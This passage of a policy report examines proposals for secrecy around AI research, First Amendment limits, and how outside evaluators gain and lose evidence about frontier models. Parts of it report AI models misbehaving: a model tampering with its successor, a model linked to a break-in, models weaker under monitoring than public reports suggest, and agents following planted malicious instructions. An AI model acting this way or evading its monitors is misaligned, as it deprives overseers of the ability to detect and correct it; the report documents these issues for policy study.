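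Relying on one agency also makes the testing fragile. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The statement did not mention the nuclear tests. If the government ever dropped those tests because of a political quarrel, no university could take over, because none would have the secrets.

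### Keeping secrets from rivals

The nuclear rule covers a narrow subject. Since 2024 several authors have argued for similar secrecy around AI research itself.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that companies would soon build AI more capable than people and that China would steal it. He wanted to protect the weights of future models, because anyone who copies them gets the benefit of all the work that went into them. He also wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing power. He thought protecting these secrets was more urgent, because companies were already discovering them and their employees were discussing them at parties.

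Aschenbrenner believed that companies needed the government's help to keep out Chinese intelligence. Under his plan, all research staff would have security clearances and work in the kind of secure room used for classified documents. They would accept constant monitoring, know little about other projects, and have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He considered the government's power to "threaten imprisonment for leaking secrets" an advantage. His list of security measures includes no provision for outside researchers.

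OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner earlier that year, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. The company said it fired him for leaking sensitive information. Under the system he proposed, an employee accused of the same thing could go to prison.

Aschenbrenner's fear of theft was reasonable. A few months before the essay appeared, the government had announced the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI code from Google for use in China. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and warned that otherwise they would leak crucial discoveries within one or two years. Estimates from 2026 that Chinese models were 90 days behind fit his warning, but Chinese companies may also have caught up through distillation or their own research.

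A more detailed plan came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the government on AI and national security. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year working out how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, calls for new data centres with "security baked in from the ground up" and close links to intelligence operations against rival projects. They also worried that staff could spy for China, because many researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals and China recruits spies through family and financial ties. A project that acted on this worry would have to vet its scientists, and would probably turn away some of the best.

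Unlike Aschenbrenner's list of security measures, their plan includes some oversight. They wanted "democratic accountability" and safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But a chain of command only determines who may give an order, so it would not help an outside scientist who thought the project's safety tests were bad.

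The plan itself is hard for outsiders to judge. Much of its evidence comes from unnamed insiders, including a claim that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The published version also has some passages blacked out. One of these gaps interrupts a sentence about what the project should be able to do to America's rivals, so readers can't fully debate that objective.

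Harris and Harris also report that companies were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. A government project might well let those researchers talk to officials, but they would then have less freedom to talk to journalists or to colleagues at universities.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also worried about rivals, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argued against a secret government project because other countries would probably notice it and might sabotage it. They still wanted tight security for the weights of dangerous models, largely to keep terrorists from getting them. Keeping only the weights secret would hinder outside testers much less than Aschenbrenner's plan, since most of them already work without the weights and could keep questioning employees about methods.

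### Slowing dangerous work

Other people want restrictions because they think AI is advancing too fast, whoever is ahead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how countries could enforce an international halt to superintelligence development. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that such a system could kill everyone. The agreement he envisions would limit computer chips. It would also ban research that makes frontier models more capable, because better methods could otherwise make up for the missing chips. He leaves open exactly which research countries should ban.

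Such a ban would be hard to enforce by monitoring computers. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Enforcement would therefore have to involve monitoring people, and he estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

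Many of the 28 measures Scher examines would do that, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, lie detectors and sting operations. Organisations that do high-risk work would also have to submit their results for review before publishing them, and he cites the born-secret rule as a precedent. Other measures could help independent critics. He proposes secure channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers, and wants third parties to test models for unexplained improvements. He also warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse some of the measures for "political repression" and the "suppression of legitimate research".

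A critic of AI companies can consistently want these restrictions. Someone who thinks a line of research could kill everyone may reasonably accept less openness about it, much as Leo Szilard did with fission in 1939. But the restrictions could also apply to critics' own work. For example, a university researcher might find a cheap way to retrain a company's model that removes its safeguards and also makes it better at programming. Her paper would be strong evidence that the company's safety claims are wrong. But readers could also learn from it how to make a more capable model, so a reviewer could have good grounds for blocking publication.

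### What the Constitution would allow

According to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), no federal agency now has the power to classify private AI research in general. They consider classification a sound way to restrict dangerous AI but conclude that Congress would have to authorise it clearly. In a 2022 case about power stations, the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need such authorisation to decide questions of great economic or political importance. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act instead, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict research.

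Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act, but the law would then face First Amendment challenges. The constitutional problem arises when the government enforces a paper's classification, for example by asking a judge to block publication, because classifying a paper does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. Mark and Scher expect that the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the nuclear cases, officials could point to the damage atomic bombs had already done. There was nothing comparable for AI when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, and they found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of speculative dangers.

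The government would have a better case today for keeping some findings secret, such as a practical attack on the encryption that banks use. A more efficient training method is much further from causing harm, because someone would first have to build a dangerous model with it and then misuse or lose control of that model. A judge who applied the test strictly would probably allow secrecy for the attack but not for the training method. But Aschenbrenner most urgently wanted to protect such methods.

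The law on computer code is less settled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and the government said he needed an export licence. Bernstein argued that this was a prior restraint, and a federal judge agreed. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. The case ended without a binding ruling, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Other courts have often recognised that code can express ideas, but have still let the government regulate what the code does.

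Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms companies use to train models, because engineers write them, discuss them and study them in university courses. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because a large model can have trillions of them, nobody discusses them individually, and they serve as instructions to a machine.

That view is sensible for the whole file but less convincing when a scientist publishes part of it. If she prints a few hundred weights to show how a model detects that someone is testing it, she is using them to make an argument to other scientists. A court might protect her paper and still let the government stop the company from releasing the model.

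Mark and Scher expect the government to have an easier time requiring licences to release models than imposing secrecy on research. Courts can accept a licensing system that affects speech if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court and the government must justify a refusal. If Congress ever made the programme under Executive Order 14409 compulsory, its classified threshold would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards.

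They also want Congress to exempt the new regulator from some usual procedures, because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules. One of these is the public comment period, usually 30 to 60 days, when anyone may respond to a proposed rule. Their concern about speed is fair, but a university could use the comment period to point out that a definition would make its safety research illegal.

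A constitutional right to publish would not protect every critic. Mark and Scher note that trials over leaks can force the government to reveal more secrets, so officials often prefer administrative penalties. A company scientist with a clearance might therefore lose access to her work, as James Doyle did at Los Alamos, without a judge considering whether she had a right to speak.

### A cautious researcher and a vague law

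If Congress adapted the definition of restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it could make secret "all data concerning the training of highly capable AI models", whoever produced it. A researcher who found a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards would then have to decide whether to publish it.

Her method clearly concerns training, but she can't tell whether the model counts as "highly capable", because the threshold is classified. Her university's lawyer asks whether she has reason to believe that the paper could help a foreign country. She has to admit that a Chinese company could use it, as it could use almost any good paper on AI. The lawyer thinks the chance of prosecution is low, perhaps one in 200, but she would be risking prison for one article. She could ask officials for advice, but the editors of The Progressive ended up in court after doing that.

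Under a secrecy law, an independent researcher might publish her finding that a model's safeguards can be removed but leave out the method, even though no official has told her to. If the company replies that its own staff tried to remove the safeguards and failed, she can't prove her claim, even if she is right.

The wording of a secrecy law would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Most physicists in 1946 could avoid Restricted Data by working on something other than bombs, nuclear fuel and reactors. AI researchers use similar training methods for translation programs, medical software and models that can hack, so a broad definition would cover people who had never thought of their work as dangerous.

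Congress could reduce the problem by writing a narrow law. The law could restrict working attack methods and the weights of models above a published threshold, while leaving general research alone. It could also make publishing a crime only if an official has already told the person in writing that the material is secret. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds even for nuclear information, and a proper process for dealing with the government. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for smaller developers.

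A court could strike down a law for being too vague, but somebody would probably have to risk breaking it first. In the born-secret rule's eighty years, no appeals court has settled how much it covers.

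## Where AI's outside critics get their evidence today

Congress has not made AI research secret, and outsiders can still learn a good deal about frontier models. How much they learn depends mainly on what the companies release, publish or agree to show them.

### Evidence open to anyone

A released model is the easiest kind to test. Vals AI could work out how much of Claude Fable 5's score on a set of science questions came from a weaker model's help, because it could put the questions to Fable 5 itself. Rival companies can test each other's products the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can "explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". A control on who may use a released model stops people from testing it, as the export order of June 2026 did for eighteen days, but a secret government benchmark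 does not.

Some research requires access to a model's weights because it involves examining and changing the model's internal activity, which a chatbot interface doesn't allow. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a failure in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. Removing the pattern largely stopped the behaviour, even in versions of the model trained on different data.

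A ban on releasing weights would end such work on new American models, though it would not apply to Alibaba's. Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models at release. A researcher using V4 won't find a danger that appears only in the strongest models.

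Papers and safety reports let critics check a company's work without access to its models. In 2026, Paskov and colleagues used such documents to show that most open-weight models had received little suitable testing. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on what it discloses. For example, OpenAI gets a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it. A company can score well even if some of what it disclosed is false. Compulsory review before publication could cut off this evidence, as could a company's decision to publish less.

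Government institutes can test models that a university could not afford to run at scale. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. Publishing such a result does the American government little harm, because it embarrasses a foreign rival. Publishing an equally bad result about an American company would be more impressive. Officials can end this source of evidence simply by telling the center to stop publishing, as they reportedly did in 2026.

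### Access on a company's terms

Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late to catch some dangers. The behaviour behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. A model could also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, or tamper with the model that will replace it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

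In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access and said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work.

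In October Anthropic announced one such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, now work at Anthropic using the company's equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

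Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of new evaluators, which is close to a veto. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that depends on a company for fees and tools is not an independent critic of it, even if its staff are honest.

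OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its agreement with Apollo does not let OpenAI demand that a finding be removed just because it is unfavourable.

The limits on subject matter are more serious. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, so OpenAI cannot veto its conclusions about released models. But Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. The full findings go to a committee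 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

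METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups. Her criticism is fair, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce is allowed to report which requests OpenAI turned down, so readers will at least know roughly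 where the gaps are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, to explain the limits of Apollo's work, as essential.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, much as President Nixon got rid of his science advisers. But METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. Its May review (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research.

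### Evidence missing from the public version

In October 2026 METR reviewed what another Anthropic risk report said about misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe this way was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

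METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company's public report describes nine occasions when its monitors caught a model misbehaving, and the private version adds four that they missed. A reader of the public version might think the monitors catch nearly everything, when they missed about a third of the known cases. METR's readers cannot check its judgement of the real examples, but they know which way the missing evidence would shift the conclusion.

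Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research show a smaller gap. In August it told the public that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have fit a factor of 1.3 equally well. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

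METR then studied the speed-up itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss, though they found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. Much of that content also had several plausible interpretations, but no second group of experts could see it and judge whether they agreed with METR's.

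The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. It could also be a good safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But that information includes much of the evidence a critic would need, because the danger and the commercial advantage both come from AI's ability to speed up research.

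Redactions do not always matter this much. METR had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the gaps noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### How redaction differs from classification

An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement can lose her access and face a lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime, but an outsider is free to publish what she works out herself. Someone with a clearance who leaks classified defence information can go to prison for up to ten years.

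An evaluator who disagrees with a redaction can appeal only within the company. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee that will receive its full report. Members of the public have stronger formal rights against the government, because they can request a classified record and sue if officials refuse to release it, but they have no equivalent right to a company's records. An evaluator's best recourse is probably publicity, since a company that has promised independent scrutiny looks bad when its evaluators complain.

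Company secrets have no expiry date, but a company can give one up whenever it likes, and it has less reason to keep one after its rivals catch up, which can take only months in AI. If officials classified a training method in 2026 under the ordinary ten-year default, it could still be classified in 2036, long after students had learned it from textbooks.

The greatest loss from classification might be METR's right to describe what the public evidence leaves out. If the government acquired control of the evidence about Anthropic's monitoring and classified it, METR would need official approval to publish even a general description. Officials could treat even the statement that the secret examples are worse than the public ones as secret. In 1970, senators learned that the Pentagon had misdescribed a secret report on missile defence only because two cleared advisers were willing to contradict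 the Pentagon.

### What happens to employees who speak out

Some evidence reaches the public only because insiders talk. Reuters relied on people with private knowledge of the negotiations to report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over evaluators' publications. Wider use of security clearances would make such conversations riskier, even when insiders revealed no secrets.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to officials, not people who talk to journalists or outside scientists. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the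 power to act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Suppose an engineer learns that her company cut a safety test short and then boasted about the result. If the company broke no law and nobody can link the test to a disaster on that scale, the Act may not protect her. It would not protect her for sending the details to a university critic.

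Federal law lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, without being liable for the disclosure. Company policies may offer more protection. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's expanded whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But a company can change its own policy, and a good procedure for raising concerns internally doesn't give outsiders any information.

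In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. That does not show that OpenAI fired him for helping them. He could still criticise the company afterwards, and wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access was "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

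Classification would narrow these options further. The main federal whistleblower law protects government employees who reveal wrongdoing to the public, but not if the information is classified. Employees must take classified complaints to an inspector general or another approved recipient, such as certain members of Congress. Staff and contractors at intelligence agencies, including the NSA, have similar channels. If one of them learned that the NSA's benchmark had a broken scoring program, she could tell the agency's inspector general, but not the researchers most likely to understand the fault, unless they had clearances and a need to know.

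Her legal protection would also be harder to enforce. Federal law forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. She would depend mostly on reviewers within the government. James Doyle turned to such reviewers after Los Alamos classified his article, without success.

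### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of frontier AI can get more evidence than critics of nuclear weapons could in 1950. The US government controlled most nuclear material and research then, whereas private companies build AI and sell access to millions of people. A student can download DeepSeek V4, and many AI researchers publish their methods. A British or Canadian scientist who finds a flaw in a released model doesn't need the US government's permission to write about it.

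In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons points out that nuclear weapons kill people directly, while a released model causes harm later, through misuse. She also cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful technology that the public can use and improve.

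These are good reasons not to treat a model as a kind of bomb, but they matter less for comparing what happens to critics under institutions that both run a programme and control the evidence about it. Fallout and reactor accidents had little in common physically, but the AEC could limit outsiders' access to evidence about both. Gibbons herself finds the analogy useful for thinking about institutions. She compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a company chief executive's power to release a dangerous model, and worries about leaving such decisions to one person.

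The institutions differ too. The AEC had the born-secret rule, and no such law covers AI research in general. The AEC also had no domestic rivals, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to point out each other's mistakes. The comparison is therefore weak for released models. It would be stronger if Congress adopted the proposals to copy nuclear secrecy, some of which cite the born-secret rule or the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Officials who accept the analogy that Gibbons rejects are also more likely to build institutions like the AEC, which would make the analogy more accurate.

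The comparison is already fairly close for unreleased models. The models that found the encryption weaknesses in 2026 were unreleased, and so is at least one of the models that Transluce is allowed to examine but not to publish results about. The NSA's benchmark and threshold are secret, and the White House has not published the framework for testing new models. Foreign critics and open-weight models are little help here. A scientist in Toronto can publish whatever she likes about an unreleased American model but has no way to test it.
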